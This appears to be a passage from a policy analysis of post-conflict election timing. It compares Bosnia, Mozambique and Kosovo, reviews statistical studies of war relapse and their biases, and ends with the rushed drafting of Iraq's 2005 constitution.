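Bosnia's deadline was much tighter. The Dayton Peace Agreement, signed in Paris on 14 December 1995, required elections within six months and allowed one three-month extension. Alihodžić, Matatu and Raffoul (2019), in *Timing and Sequencing of Transitional Elections*, say the drafters wanted to give the new institutions legitimacy and make room for moderate, multi-ethnic parties. American politics also influenced the deadline. President Bill Clinton had told Americans that their soldiers would be in Bosnia for about a year, and he was standing for re-election in November 1996.

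The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which ran the elections, used the whole extension, and Bosnians voted on 14 September 1996, exactly nine months after the signing. The war had displaced nearly half of the country's 4.37 million people. Landmines covered large areas, and many people could not travel freely. Officials used the 1991 census as a voter list, although much of it was out of date, and they added more errors when they scanned it. These errors prevented many people from voting.

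Dayton set a date for elections, but it also required the OSCE to certify, before calling the vote, that elections could be effective in the circumstances. The OSCE's chairman, the Swiss foreign minister Flavio Cotti, warned that without minimal preconditions the vote would bring "pseudo-democratic legitimisation of extreme nationalist power structures". He gave the go-ahead anyway in June. The main nationalist parties of the Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats, which had led their communities through the war, won 36 of the 42 seats in the national parliament's lower house and all three seats in the shared presidency.

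In this case there is good evidence that the date lowered the quality of the work. The agreement required national elections by September but called for municipal ones only "if feasible". After large-scale abuse of the registration rules, the OSCE postponed the municipal vote for a year. Officials used the time to open registration centres across the country and had voters register in person. The new system had its own faults, since election staff verified only about 25,000 of the 70,000 provisional ballots cast by people whose names were missing from the lists. But the municipal elections still had a better register than the national ones.

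The date probably did less to help the nationalists win. They had also won in 1990, before the war, with vote shares that largely matched the ethnic make-up of the population. In an analysis that the Kofi Annan Foundation reprints, the International Crisis Group called the 1990 election "a poor ethnic census". Dayton's rules also favoured ethnic politics. Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs each had their own seat in the presidency, so nationalist candidates didn't need votes from other communities.

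By the 1998 elections the nationalists had lost a little ground, and the Crisis Group credited foreign intervention for the changes since 1996. NATO troops had seized the Bosnian Serb television transmitters, and international officials had dismissed hardliners and cut off their money. Paris could reasonably cite this as support, because he wants outsiders to change conditions before a vote. It also suggests that waiting two years without such intervention would have changed little.

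Bosnia did not go back to war. All three armies still existed, but more than 50,000 NATO-led troops stood between them. The early date had been attractive because it offered an exit, but foreign soldiers stayed for years. The OSCE, whose mandate originally covered only the first elections, kept a leading role through six rounds of voting over five years.

### Mozambique's later vote

Mozambique is the closest thing to a test of what Angola might have done differently. Like Angola, it was a former Portuguese colony where a one-party government had fought a long war against a rebel movement, in this case Renamo. The two sides signed a peace agreement in Rome on 4 October 1992, while Angola's peace process was collapsing, and promised elections within a year. That December, UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali told the Security Council that because of what had happened in Angola, Mozambique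 should not vote until both sides had carried out the military parts of the agreement.

Both sides were slow to send their soldiers to the assembly camps, and the October 1993 deadline passed. Demobilisation began in March 1994 and was largely complete by the end of August. Mozambicans voted from 27 to 29 October. Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, announced a boycott on the eve of the vote but dropped it within about a day under foreign pressure. He lost to President Joaquim Chissano by 53 percent to 34 and went into opposition.

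| | Angola | Bosnia | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from agreement to vote | 16 months | 9 months | Almost 25 months |
| Wartime armies on polling day | Formally dissolved, but UNITA kept most of its men | All three still existed | Largely demobilised |
| Foreign military presence | About 350 unarmed observers | More than 50,000 NATO-led troops | More than 6,000 UN troops |
| Guaranteed share of the presidency | None | One seat for each community | None |
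| Aftermath | War within weeks | No war, wartime parties in office | No war for almost two decades |

Winner-take-all rules alone cannot explain Angola's war, because Mozambique had them too, and Dhlakama did not go back to war even though Chissano refused to share power after he won. Unfinished demobilisation is not enough to explain it either, since Bosnia's armies were intact and stayed in their barracks. Of the three countries, only Angola combined armed rivals with almost no foreign soldiers.

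The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the postponement, because Mozambique had other advantages. UNITA could pay for a war with diamonds, while Renamo had no comparable income and had lost its main backer when South Africa's government changed course. Donors also made defeat easier to accept by paying, through a United Nations trust fund, for Renamo to become a political party. Dhlakama might therefore have accepted defeat even if the election had been held in October 1993.

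Mozambique also had a deadline. When Boutros-Ghali visited in October 1993, he got both leaders to agree to a new timetable with elections by October 1994, and the Security Council pressed them to keep to it. The soldiers had barely moved during the first year. Under the second deadline, with thousands of peacekeepers in the country and money to pay the men who went home, demobilisation took about six months.

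## The case for conditions instead of dates

Boutros-Ghali was asking for a conditional commitment when he told the Security Council that Mozambique should not vote until both armies had carried out the military terms of the peace agreement. People who favour such commitments think that an interim authority should hand over power once the country is ready, and that nobody can know a year in advance when that will be. They also think a condition gives the parties a reason to act, because soldiers who want an election have to disarm to get one, whereas under a fixed date they can wait for polling day.

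This reasoning fails when those in power do not want the election. A ruler who expects to lose gains from every month the condition goes unmet, and he may be best placed to prevent it from being met. Mali's military ruler can stay until the country is "pacified", and South Sudan's leaders cited unfinished preparations when they postponed the 2024 vote.

### Kosovo's "standards before status"

Kosovo had a different kind of ruler, a United Nations mission whose officials would not be standing for office there. NATO's bombing campaign forced Serbian troops out of the province in June 1999. The Security Council then put Kosovo under UN administration without deciding whether it would become independent, as most of its ethnic Albanian majority wanted, or remain under Belgrade. The UN let Kosovars elect municipal councils in 2000 and an assembly in 2001, but it withheld the decision on Kosovo's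 final status, and with it the end of its own rule.

In April 2002 the head of the mission, the German diplomat Michael Steiner, told the Security Council that Kosovo would have to meet a set of benchmarks before anyone discussed its status. They covered eight areas:

- working democratic institutions
- the rule of law
- freedom of movement
- the return of refugees and the rights of minorities
- the economy
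- property rights
- dialogue with Belgrade
- the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency force made up largely of former guerrillas

The UN published a full description of the standards only in December 2003 and a detailed plan for meeting them in March 2004. The mission assessed progress, and the Secretary-General reported to the Security Council, where Russia, Serbia's main supporter, had a veto.

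Because the mission still controlled the police and the courts, it was partly judging its own work, and it held Kosovo's ministers responsible for results they could not produce. Other standards depended on people who had reason to want the policy to fail. Kosovo's government could not hold a dialogue with Belgrade unless Belgrade took part, nor could it make displaced Serbs come home. If meeting the standards brought independence closer, Serbia's leaders were better off if the standards went unmet. Even if Kosovo had met every standard, it would have earned only talks about its status.

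In November 2003 the United States and the five other members of the Contact Group, which coordinated policy on the Balkans, promised to review progress in mid-2005. The "standards before status" policy now had a date, but only for a review. Four months later, riots across Kosovo killed 19 people and drove about 4,000 others, mostly Serbs, from their homes. Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat, examined the situation at the Secretary-General's request and reported in 2004 that the policy lacked credibility. He proposed a shorter list of priorities and an earlier start to the talks.

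Eide carried out the promised review in 2005. He found that Kosovo had built institutions and passed laws, but that its courts were weak and few Serbs had returned. He recommended opening talks anyway, arguing that there would never be a good moment for them. The Security Council agreed that October. The talks produced no settlement, and Kosovo declared independence in February 2008.

The UN dropped its conditions because waiting had come to look more dangerous than going ahead without them. The riots had other causes, including unemployment and inflammatory reports that Serbs had driven Albanian children into a river, so they are only moderate evidence that open-ended waiting causes violence. Kosovo is better evidence that conditions can fail even when the judge has no wish to stay in power, if the people who have to meet them are unable to.

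### Carothers against Mansfield and Snyder

The main academic argument about delaying democracy concerned countries where an autocrat would rule in the meantime. Carothers (2007), in *How Democracies Emerge*, argued against the idea that a country needs the rule of law and a well-functioning state before it attempts democracy. He thought this idea depended on the false premise that autocracies are better than democratising countries at building both.

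*Rule of Law Temptations* (Carothers 2009) argues that the rule of law threatens autocrats. Independent judges can rule against them, and a civil service with its own authority can refuse their orders. An autocrat may want predictable contracts for investors, but he can have considerable economic growth without letting courts restrain him. Democratic governments are often corrupt and short-sighted too, but Carothers saw no built-in conflict between holding democratic office and strengthening the courts, because changes of government break up established networks of influence and a free press exposes abuses. He pointed to Latin America, where generations of authoritarian rulers left both the state and the law weak, though many claimed to be strengthening them.

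The same article explains why preconditions suit rulers who do not want elections. Chinese officials and Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, both argued that their countries had to modernise the state first. The theory gave them "a principled justification" for refusing to democratise, because a ruler who accepts it can describe repression as preparation for democracy. Carothers also doubted that anyone could keep the public waiting. When an authoritarian government collapses, as Indonesia's did in the late 1990s, citizens usually demand elections whether or not experts think the country is ready.

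He accepted that a country needs basic order and a state with a monopoly on force before it opens up political competition, and he objected only to waiting for capable and impartial institutions. He proposed gradualism instead. Where an autocrat rules, outsiders would push for small but real openings, such as local elections and room for independent associations and media. Where some competition already exists, they would try to make it more meaningful. He thought a rapid move to free elections was right for only some countries, and in others he saw no sign of movement towards pluralism.

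Mansfield and Snyder (2007), in *Exchange*, repeated their warning about civil and international war, and replied that states that already had a functioning bureaucracy and the beginnings of a sound legal system had often democratised peacefully. They concluded that democracy promoters should build institutions before encouraging mass elections "whenever possible". They also worried that a badly timed election can mobilise nationalist or sectarian movements that remain strong enough to block democracy for decades, so a country cannot simply improve on a bad first election later. At a Carnegie Endowment (2007) debate in January, Snyder had stressed the serious harm done by failed democratisation and asked foreign governments to give elections less priority.

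According to his own summary for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Debate on “Sequencing”* (Carothers 2007), Carothers answered that Mansfield and Snyder had misdescribed his view and left his central claims untouched. In the same exchange, Francis Fukuyama pointed out that states have often been built by violence, which fits badly with creating liberal institutions. Sheri Berman argued that today's successful democracies followed no common sequence and that their paths were often turbulent.

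The two sides agreed more than the titles of their articles suggest. Both thought that a country needs some kind of state first and should not be rushed into a national election without one. They disagreed about what happens while elections are postponed. Mansfield and Snyder had evidence that democratising with weak institutions is dangerous, based on what the Cato Institute's notice on *Electing to Fight* describes as nearly 200 years of historical data. That evidence does not show that postponing elections produces strong institutions. Carothers had good reasons to expect that postponement usually does not, but his examples do not show that early elections would have been safe in the same countries.

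*State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*, a later post on the political science blog The Loop, partly supports Carothers. It reports that the order in which countries built their institutions made little difference to economic growth, though this doesn't settle the dispute about war. It also suggests that people who want the state built first exaggerate how willing autocrats are to build it.

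Neither side was writing mainly about interim authorities. An autocrat who promises reform has his own regime to protect, while a transitional council may have only a one-year mandate and some ministries. Gradualism is also harder to apply once the old regime has fallen, because somebody has to govern straight away. But interim authorities raise the same question of whether the people who benefit from delay also decide when it ends.

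### A toy comparison

To see how much that question matters, suppose a charter fixes an election for month 12, and there is a 70 percent chance that the country won't be ready by then. A vote held before the country is ready does 10 units of harm, and a vote held when it is ready does none. The expected harm from the fixed date is 0.7 × 10 = 7 units.

Under a conditional commitment, the vote takes place only when somebody declares the country ready. Assume that this always causes some delay, because even a ready country needs time for the checks, and that the delay does 2 units of harm. There is also a chance *q* that the declaration never comes and the ruler entrenches himself, which does another 20 units of harm. If the declaration does come, assume that it is correct. The expected harm from waiting is then 20*q* + 2.

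The two arrangements are equally good when 20*q* + 2 = 7, which gives *q* = 0.25. If the chance that the ruler never declares readiness is above 25 percent, the fixed date is better, even though it will probably produce an unready vote.

| Who declares the country ready | Chance that the declaration never comes | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of the fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent panel | 5% | 3 | 7 |
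| A commission whose members the ruler appoints | 40% | 10 | 7 |
| The ruler himself | 60% | 14 | 7 |

The country is equally unprepared in every row, so two people could agree about its condition but disagree about the date because they trust different judges. The same problem affects AI developers who promise to pause if their own tests reveal a danger.

The better choice still depends on readiness. If the chance of an unready vote were 30 percent instead of 70, the expected loss from a fixed date would be only 3, and the fixed date would be better whenever *q* exceeded 5 percent.

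A judge who is independent of the ruler can still be inaccurate. A foreign certifier who wants to go home may approve every country. This never entrenches a ruler, but votes are as likely to be unready as before and the checks still cause delay, for a total of 7 + 2 = 9. In Bosnia, the OSCE's chairman gave the go-ahead in 1996 after publicly warning about the conditions, which suggests that the danger is real.

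The comparison also overstates the case for dates, because it assumes that the ruler keeps them. If he ignores the date and entrenches himself 20 percent of the time, the expected loss under a fixed date is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.6, and the date is better than the condition only if *q* is above 38 percent. A date protects a country from a reluctant ruler only to the extent that dates are harder to evade than conditions.

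### Mixed designs

Negotiators can usually find a compromise between a bare date and a bare condition. A common one is a date with a limited extension, such as Bosnia's six months with three more allowed. The parties may decline the extra time, as Iraq's politicians did with their constitution in 2005.

Extra months do not guarantee better work. In the Central African Republic, where rebels seized power in March 2013, the transition was supposed to last 18 months and took 33, according to Alihodžić and colleagues. Insecurity, late funding and trouble delivering election materials caused much of the delay. The authorities were still rushing at the end. Some ballot papers for the legislative election carried the wrong symbols or photographs, and some candidates appeared in the wrong constituency. The Constitutional Court annulled the whole first round of that election.

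Negotiators can also attach conditions to a date without giving anyone the power to enforce them. Parties in what is now North Macedonia did this in the Pržino Agreement, which the European Union helped to broker during a political crisis in 2015. They planned an early election for April 2016 and agreed to carry out reforms first, including a less partisan judiciary, more balanced media and a clearer separation between the ruling party and the state. The ruling party, confident of winning, obstructed the reforms while insisting on the election. Alihodžić and colleagues report that the parties moved the vote to June and then to December, but put the wider reforms aside. Officials had only partly revised the voter register by polling day. The ruling party came first, but the opposition formed a majority coalition and took office after a stalemate and violence in parliament. The critics of dates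 were right that preparing for an election can crowd out other reforms, but the election still removed a government that had been blocking them.

An independent certifier is meant to prevent this. The parties name a date, and a body that will not govern afterwards can refuse to let the vote go ahead. South Africa gave its Constitutional Court a similar power over the text of a new constitution. In Nepal, the main parties and the Maoist rebels, who had just ended their insurgency, wanted to elect a constituent assembly in June 2007. The Election Commission postponed the vote until November because it found that there was no election law yet and that security was inadequate. India's government feared that delay would make the politics worse. After violence, boycott threats and more negotiations, the parties moved the vote again, to April 2008, when it took place. The commission had a good reason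 to postpone the vote, and anyone could check it, since officials cannot run an election without a law.

Another design lets conditions influence when a vote happens but sets a deadline for it. The 2001 peace agreement for Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea, required a referendum on independence between 10 and 15 years after the region elected its first autonomous government. Progress on weapons disposal and good governance would help determine the date within that window. The first election took place four years after the agreement, once disarmament was done. Bougainvilleans held the referendum in late 2019, before the deadline, and about 98 percent voted for independence.

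In the toy comparison, a deadline makes it much less dangerous to let an untrustworthy ruler judge readiness. Suppose the vote must happen by month 18 even if the ruler never declares readiness, and the chance of an unready vote has fallen to 50 percent by then. A ruler who refuses to declare readiness would cause an expected loss of 5 instead of 20. Even with a 60 percent chance that he refuses, the total expected loss is 0.6 × 5 + 2 = 5, less than the fixed date's 7. This improvement disappears if he can also ignore the deadline.

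Finally, a country can vote in stages, so that a delay to one election does not stop all the others. Tunisians elected a constituent assembly in 2011, ten months after their uprising, and a parliament and president only in 2014, under the new constitution. Starting with local elections is close to what Carothers proposed for authoritarian countries. Supporters of holding local elections first think they are less dangerous because less is at stake, and that they allow parties to grow from below. Others want national elections first so that parties form across the whole country instead of region by region, and still others would hold both at once. The later elections in any staged plan may never happen. Liberia elected a president and legislature in 2005, but had still not held municipal elections when Alihodžić and colleagues published in 2019, because its Supreme Court had ruled that the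 president could appoint mayors.

### International IDEA's guidance

In 2019, Alihodžić and colleagues drew on such experience to write guidance for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on elections. They decline to recommend a standard interval before the first vote. They compare a "minimalist" approach, which uses an early election to make the transition appear complete, with a "substantialist" one, which fits elections into wider reform. They prefer the second "at least in principle", but think that both sides have credible arguments and that either approach needs broad agreement among the parties to work.

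Most of their advice therefore concerns how to choose a date. Negotiators should consult election specialists and include civil society, minorities, women and young people as well as the armed factions. They should plan for a series of elections, because one vote seldom settles whether a democracy lasts, and avoid power-sharing terms that keep former fighters in office permanently. They should also be wary of vague peace agreements, which leave room to adjust to practical problems but also let politicians obstruct the process and hold out for more concessions. Parties that leave the date open need a procedure they all accept for resolving disputes about it.

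This advice rests on 15 country case studies, a review of existing research, and meetings of practitioners and scholars in Accra, Dakar and The Hague. The case authors joined the discussions that produced the conclusions, so the cases and the expert opinions are not independent. Alihodžić and colleagues say they do not intend the material to yield definitive recommendations on timing. The studies are most useful for showing how people choose dates. In the countries coming out of war, Alihodžić and colleagues found no evidence that technical feasibility had been critical to the choice.

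Liberia, one of the 15, shows why the cases cannot settle which timetable is safer. West African governments that had intervened in its first civil war wanted to withdraw, and arranged an election for July 1997, less than a year after the final peace accord. Charles Taylor, a faction leader whose forces were still intact, threatened to go back to war if he lost. He won, and a second war began in 1999. After that war ended in 2003, the parties allowed just over two years before the next election, and peace held. But the United Nations had also sent a large peacekeeping force and taken long-term responsibility for the country's security, which may have mattered more than the longer timetable.

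## Do early elections bring war back? The statistical evidence

Comparing Liberia's 1997 and 2005 elections cannot show how timing affected the outcome, because so much else had changed between them. Political scientists have tried to get around this problem by comparing many countries. Several report that early elections are dangerous, and a few report the opposite. They disagree partly because they define "early" differently.

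### The evidence for waiting

Later researchers usually start from Brancati and Snyder's *Time to Kill*, which uses data on elections after civil wars between 1945 and 2008. It finds that voting soon after the fighting ends substantially raises the risk of another war. Losers may go straight back to fighting, and winners can cause a war years later if their arbitrary and exploitative rule gives opponents new grievances.

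Phayal's doctoral dissertation, *Mass Fears, Strong Leaders and the Risk of Renewed Conflict* (2016), reports, citing Brancati and Snyder, that the average wait for a first postwar election fell from 5.6 years before 1989 to 2.7 years afterwards. Peace lasted after the election in only about half of the cases.

Flores and Nooruddin (2012), in *The Effect of Elections on Postconflict Peace and Reconstruction*, reached a similar result by a different argument. An armed group that disarms and then loses an election cannot force the winners to keep their promises. According to the Mershon Center's project summary, *Voting for Peace*, it may also suffer reprisals that stop it from ever running again. The group therefore has reason to keep its weapons until after the vote. Flores and Nooruddin expected this problem to be worst in countries with no experience of democracy, where nobody has seen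 a winner respect the losers' rights.

In the statistical models, early elections hastened the return of conflict, particularly in new democracies. Delaying elections by two years in new democracies, or one year in more established ones, could help prevent this. The Mershon Center describes the safer period as the third year after the war or later.

According to *Free and Fair Elections, Violence and Conflict* (2010), Håvard Hegre and Hanne Fjelde found no evidence that post-war elections reduce conflict in the short term, and a higher risk of civil war around them. Their result provides little evidence about when to hold elections, since an election could be equally risky whenever a country holds it.

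### Evidence against waiting

An analysis of wars since 1970 in Good Authority's *Why do countries relapse into war?* supports holding elections early. Countries that had held a national election within the previous five years were about 56 percent less likely to relapse, and each year of postponement raised the likelihood of relapse by 6 percent. If that increase compounds, a two-year delay raises the risk by about 12 percent and a ten-year delay by nearly 80 percent.

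The 56 percent figure is hard to interpret. A country sliding back towards war may cancel its election, in which case the risk of war prevented the election. An election within the previous five years could also be a country's fourth or fifth, so the measure partly identifies countries that hold regular elections. The same analysis found that the risk of relapse was 82 percent lower in democracies than under other regimes.

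Phayal (2014), presenting preliminary results in *Post-Conflict Elections and Recurrence of Violence*, suspected that the effect of timing "may be spurious". He argued that the first years of peace are dangerous with or without an election, so an early election may simply take place at a bad time. His models covered elections after conflicts between 1950 and 2010 and included how many years each country had waited to vote. The three coefficients for each year of waiting were between −0.05 and −0.07, and none was significant at the usual 5 percent level. If these are logarithms of risk, as is normal in such models, each year of delay went with a 5 to 7 percent lower risk of renewed conflict. For one of the smaller estimates, the 95 percent interval runs from about 13 percent lower risk to about 4 percent higher.

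The most recent study, Morrison's (2025) University of the Witwatersrand master's thesis *Do Early Elections Matter?*, compared 52 countries whose civil wars ended between 1990 and 2011. He counted an election as early if a country held any national or subnational vote within four years. By his count, 41 of the 52 countries did. He measured political violence five, eight and eleven years after each war, using a World Bank index of stability reversed so that higher scores mean more violence.

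Morrison estimated a more than 80 percent chance that early elections reduced violence at five and eight years. By the eleventh year the effect was weaker and more uncertain. He used 80 percent intervals, a looser standard than the 95 percent intervals political scientists usually report. He also accepts that early elections carry a greater risk of renewed war in the short term.

| Study | Coverage | How it measures timing | Result |
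|---|---|---|---|
| *Time to Kill* | Elections after civil wars, 1945–2008 | How soon after the war a country votes | Voting early substantially raises the risk of war |
| Flores and Nooruddin | Countries recovering from civil conflict | Delays of one or two years | Delay helps to prevent renewed violence |
| Phayal | Elections after conflicts, 1950–2010 | Years from the end of the conflict to the first election | Risk 5 to 7 percent lower per year of delay, not significant at the 5 percent level |
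| Good Authority | Wars since 1970 | Years of postponement | Risk 6 percent higher per year of delay |
| Morrison | 52 countries whose wars ended in 1990–2011 | Any election within four years | Probably less violence after five and eight years |

Some of these results are compatible. Mozambique, the critics' best example of patience, waited almost 25 months to vote, yet its election counts as early in Morrison's thesis. An election in the third year fits both his results and those of Flores and Nooruddin. Elections could be too early in the first two years and too late in the tenth, and a model that assigns the same effect to every year of delay would miss that pattern.

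### Why the election date is not random

Nobody assigns election dates at random, the way a medical trial can assign patients to a drug so that the two groups are otherwise alike. The countries that vote early may already have been more likely, or less likely, to return to war.

This example uses 200 hypothetical countries that have just ended a civil war. In 100 of them, the truce is fragile and has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. In the other 100, the peace is solid and has a 10 percent chance. Half of the 200 vote early. In the first two rows below, the election date does not affect whether peace collapses.

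| Which 100 countries vote early | Early voters that return to war | Late voters that return to war |
|---|---|---|
| 80 fragile and 20 solid | 42% | 18% |
| 20 fragile and 80 solid | 18% | 42% |
| 20 fragile and 80 solid, and voting early adds 10 percentage points of risk | 28% | 42% |

A researcher who simply compared the two groups would conclude from the first row that early elections more than double the risk of war, and from the second that they prevent it. In the third row, early elections are harmful but still look safer than late ones, because the countries that held them were safer to begin with.

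Both kinds of bias probably occur. Morrison notes from earlier research that wars ending in a negotiated settlement are more likely to restart than wars ending in victory, and that settlements tend to bring earlier elections. This can make early elections look more dangerous than they are. Some countries, however, are too violent to hold any vote, which can make early elections look safer than they are. Somalia is one of Morrison's 11 countries without an early election, but its later violence can't reasonably be blamed on the lack of one.

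Survival creates another bias, because a country can hold its first election in the fifth year of peace only if peace has lasted that long. Suppose elections have no effect on the risk of war, which is 10 percent in the second year of peace, 6 percent in the third, 3 percent in the fifth and 2 percent in the sixth. Countries that vote at the end of the first year would have a 15 percent chance of war over the next two years, compared with 5 percent for countries that vote at the end of the fourth. Early elections would look three times as dangerous as late ones, even though the timing of the vote made no difference.

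### What the researchers did about it

After modelling why some countries vote early, Brancati and Snyder used matching in *Time to Kill* to compare countries that voted early with countries that voted late but were similar in other ways likely to affect the risk of war. In the invented example, matching would compare fragile truces only with fragile ones and solid truces only with solid ones. It would correctly show that early voting had no effect in the first two rows and raised the risk by 10 percentage points in the third.

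Matching works only for differences that researchers can measure, such as whether a war ended in victory. It is hard to record whether a rebel commander privately intends to fight if he loses. If foreign diplomats sense that intention and hurry or delay the vote because of it, the matched countries still differ in something that affects both the election date and whether war returns.

Flores and Nooruddin used a survival model, according to Morrison. Such models estimate the chance that peace fails at each point, given that it has lasted until then, so they can account for the higher risk in the first years. Phayal counted only conflicts that resumed after the first election, which leaves out countries where peace collapsed before then. That should have made delay look better than it is, yet he found only a small benefit from it. But he also controlled for violence before the election, which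 would have hidden part of the harm of an early date if rushed elections are more violent.

Nooruddin deposited the data behind his and Flores's article in a public archive in November 2012, so other researchers can check the models (Nooruddin 2012). Phayal and Morrison built new datasets instead of rerunning those models. Their results therefore test the general claim about early elections but do not show whether the 2012 estimates would hold under small changes to the original analysis.

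Morrison used energy balancing, which weights countries so that those that held early elections resemble the rest on average. He balanced the two groups on how the war ended, how long it lasted, whether the United Nations intervened, economic growth and the fragility of the state. His results were similar without the weights.

The method has little data to use when one group contains only 11 countries. Morrison reports that Papua New Guinea was the only one of the 11 with a United Nations mission, compared with 46 percent of the whole sample. To match that share exactly, the weighting would have to make Papua New Guinea count for almost half of its group. Iraq is also in the group because Morrison's data list its civil war as ending in 1996. Its scores for the eighth and eleventh years, the most violent in the sample, date from after the American invasion of 2003, which had nothing to do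 with the timing of an Iraqi election.

Some of his classifications also seem to be wrong. He counts Angola as an early voter after its war ended in 2002, but it did not hold an election until September 2008. He lists Russia as having no early election after a war that ended in 2003, but Russians elected a president in March 2004. The smaller group has so few countries that moving even one could change the result.

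The sample also leaves out the failures that critics of early elections have in mind. Each country appears once, and the entries for Angola and Liberia begin with the wars that ended in 2002 and 2003, so they omit Angola's 1992 election and Liberia's 1997 election, both of which were followed by war. Finally, Morrison measured growth and state fragility in the same years as the violence, long after the early elections. If an election makes a state less fragile, holding fragility constant removes part of the benefit he wanted to measure. The thesis usefully challenges the idea that early elections do lasting damage, but it is weak evidence that they reduce violence.

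*Time to Kill* has better evidence on renewed war than the thesis because it studies that question directly and covers the conflicts that restarted, so I give it more weight.

### When an early vote is less dangerous

Findings are more consistent on the conditions surrounding early elections than on their dates. *Time to Kill* found that early elections were less risky after decisive victories, and where there was demobilisation, peacekeeping, power sharing or strong institutions. A stronger bureaucracy, better law and order and less corruption in the year of the first election were each associated with a lower chance of war. This fits Paris's argument for building institutions first, but it does not answer Carothers's objection that waiting may not produce them.

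Power sharing reassured both sides that they would keep a place in government, but Brancati and Snyder warn that in the long run it can lock former combatants into office and provoke new fighting. They also found no significant or consistent difference between countries whose first elections were national, local or both at once. This gives little support to the idea that starting with local elections makes an early vote safer.

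*Sequencing the Peace*, by Joshi, Melander and Quinn, follows comprehensive peace agreements between 1989 and 2012 and examines what the parties did before they voted. First elections could promote peace if the parties had already carried out measures to accommodate each other, but peace was much more likely to fail after elections without such measures. Phayal lists the measures as a power-sharing transitional government, amnesty and the release of prisoners. He also reports that Joshi, Melander and Quinn complain that advice to wait is of limited use to policymakers, because everyone on the ground wants an election soon.

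Phayal found in his dissertation that violence before the first election more than doubled the risk of renewed conflict. He attributes this to intimidation, arguing that frightened voters back the party most able to restart the war, hoping to keep it satisfied. But violence before an election may also be a sign that the peace is already failing.

The stakes of an election and the divisions in a country may also matter. Keels (2017) argues in *Oil Wealth, Post-Conflict Elections, and Postwar Peace Failure* that oil makes an election more dangerous because the winner gains control of wealth that cannot be moved. Cederman and colleagues found that some kinds of ethnic groups were more likely to fight after competitive elections.

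*A Farewell to Arms?*, a newer article in *International Security*, challenges the usual explanation of why post-war elections fail. It uses new data on election results and finds that losing does not by itself drive former belligerents to rearm. If that is right, Savimbi's return to war in Angola is a poor guide to what most losers do.

Researchers have also studied election violence more broadly, including violence that never becomes a war. *Explaining election violence* (2025), a review of 65 quantitative articles, found no consistent set of core predictors. This is a reason for caution about any single list of conditions that make voting safe, especially since peacekeepers and power-sharing deals, like election dates, are not randomly assigned.

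### What the data leave out

These studies record when a country voted, but not whether an interim authority had announced the date, who chose it or how often it changed. Suppose three countries vote two years after a war. The first announced that date at the start and kept to it, the second promised a vote after one year and missed the deadline, and the third named no date until the last few weeks. The studies would record the same timing for all three.

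A dataset would record that Mozambique voted after almost 25 months, but not that it had missed a deadline in October 1993 or that its leaders then agreed to a new one. A statistical benefit from voting late could come from the extra time, the second deadline or the demobilisation before the vote.

Missed election dates also affect the comparison between countries that vote early and those that vote late. When fighting forces officials to postpone an election, a country at high risk of war joins the late group and makes waiting look worse. Waiting looks better when officials postpone because they have a workable plan to disarm both sides, since this adds a country with better prospects to the late group.

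The studies also do not measure rush or legitimacy. Bosnia's 1996 election had a badly flawed voter register, but it counts as a success in a study of renewed war because the country stayed at peace. Such a study would also not identify a government that held a sound election on time but failed to convince people of its right to rule. The samples consist of countries recovering from armed conflict, so they provide little evidence about transitions after coups or uprisings, such as Burkina Faso's in 2014 and 2015.

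*The civil war puzzle revisited* (Wagner, 2016) comes closer to studying promised elections. Wagner found that elections significantly reduced the chance of renewed conflict when they were part of a peace agreement and outside observers oversaw them. This suggests that an agreed and monitored election can help keep the peace, though parties willing to accept observers may already have been less inclined to fight. An agreement can promise an election without setting a date, so testing dated commitments would require recording the first date each authority announced, who set it and every later change.

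## Constitutions, trials and truth commissions under a deadline

Many road maps also set a date for a new constitution, and some set one for trials or an inquiry into past abuses. Interim authorities are supposed to finish this work before they leave, but studies of renewed war do not measure it. Forster points out that decisions made in a temporary period have long-term effects. An elected government can replace a bad voter register before the next vote, but it may need a two-thirds majority to replace a bad clause on oil revenue. That is a reason to take time over a constitution, but rival factions may put off the hardest questions until someone makes them decide.

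### Iraq, 2005

Iraqi politicians wrote the country's interim constitution, the Transitional Administrative Law, in a hurry. *Constitutional Politics and Text in the New Iraq* (Feldman and Martinez, 2006) describes the Governing Council working day and night in late February 2004 and agreeing on the text in the early hours of 1 March, just after its deadline. Near the end, the negotiators added a protection the Kurdish parties had wanted, which let any three of Iraq's 18 provinces block a permanent constitution if two-thirds of the voters in each rejected it.

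Article 61 of the law, published in English as *Interim Constitution*, required an elected National Assembly to write the permanent constitution by 15 August 2005. A referendum would follow by 15 October and a general election by 15 December. If the assembly needed more time, its president could certify this by 1 August with the agreement of a majority, which would extend the deadline once, by six months. If the assembly neither finished nor requested an extension, it had to dissolve. Voters would then elect a new assembly, which would have up to a year to write another draft.

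Iraqis elected the assembly on 30 January. *Iraq's Constitutional Process II* (Morrow 2005) reports that party leaders took until 28 April to form a cabinet and until May to appoint a 55-member drafting committee. Most Sunni Arabs had boycotted the election or stayed at home for fear of insurgents, and Sunni Arabs held only 17 of the 275 seats. In June the assembly's leaders agreed to add 15 Sunni Arabs from outside parliament to the committee. The new members attended their first meeting on 8 July. Gunmen killed one of them on 19 July, and others stayed away for about a week.

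On 31 July the committee's chairman, Humam Hamoudi, told his colleagues that he wanted to continue until 15 September. Several senior Kurdish and Shia negotiators and most civil society leaders also wanted more time. But the American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, pressed party leaders to keep to the August date, and nobody requested the extension. On 8 August, Brown (2005) pointed out in *Constitution Drafting Update* that the assembly had a week to finish or face dissolution.

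On the same day, party leaders took the negotiations away from the committee. Two Shia and two Kurdish leaders formed the core group and met in private houses and at the American embassy. Sunni Arab committee members often asked to attend but were seldom invited. They had taken part for about four of the 28 weeks between the election and the deadline.

The committee had included nine women and members of several small minorities, but the leaders' meetings included no women and no minorities other than Kurds. The committee's draft had named the Shabak and the Armenians among the peoples of Iraq. The leaders replaced that clause with one that mentioned neither, without consulting the council that represented minorities. Ordinary members of the assembly, who were legally responsible for writing the constitution, saw no draft between 8 and 22 August.

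On the evening of 15 August, the assembly amended the law to give itself another week. Its leaders then announced three more days, then an unlimited period, apparently without amending the law again. They presented a text on 28 August and kept adjusting it in September. Iraq took extra time, but in pieces too short for proper consultation and on doubtful legal grounds.

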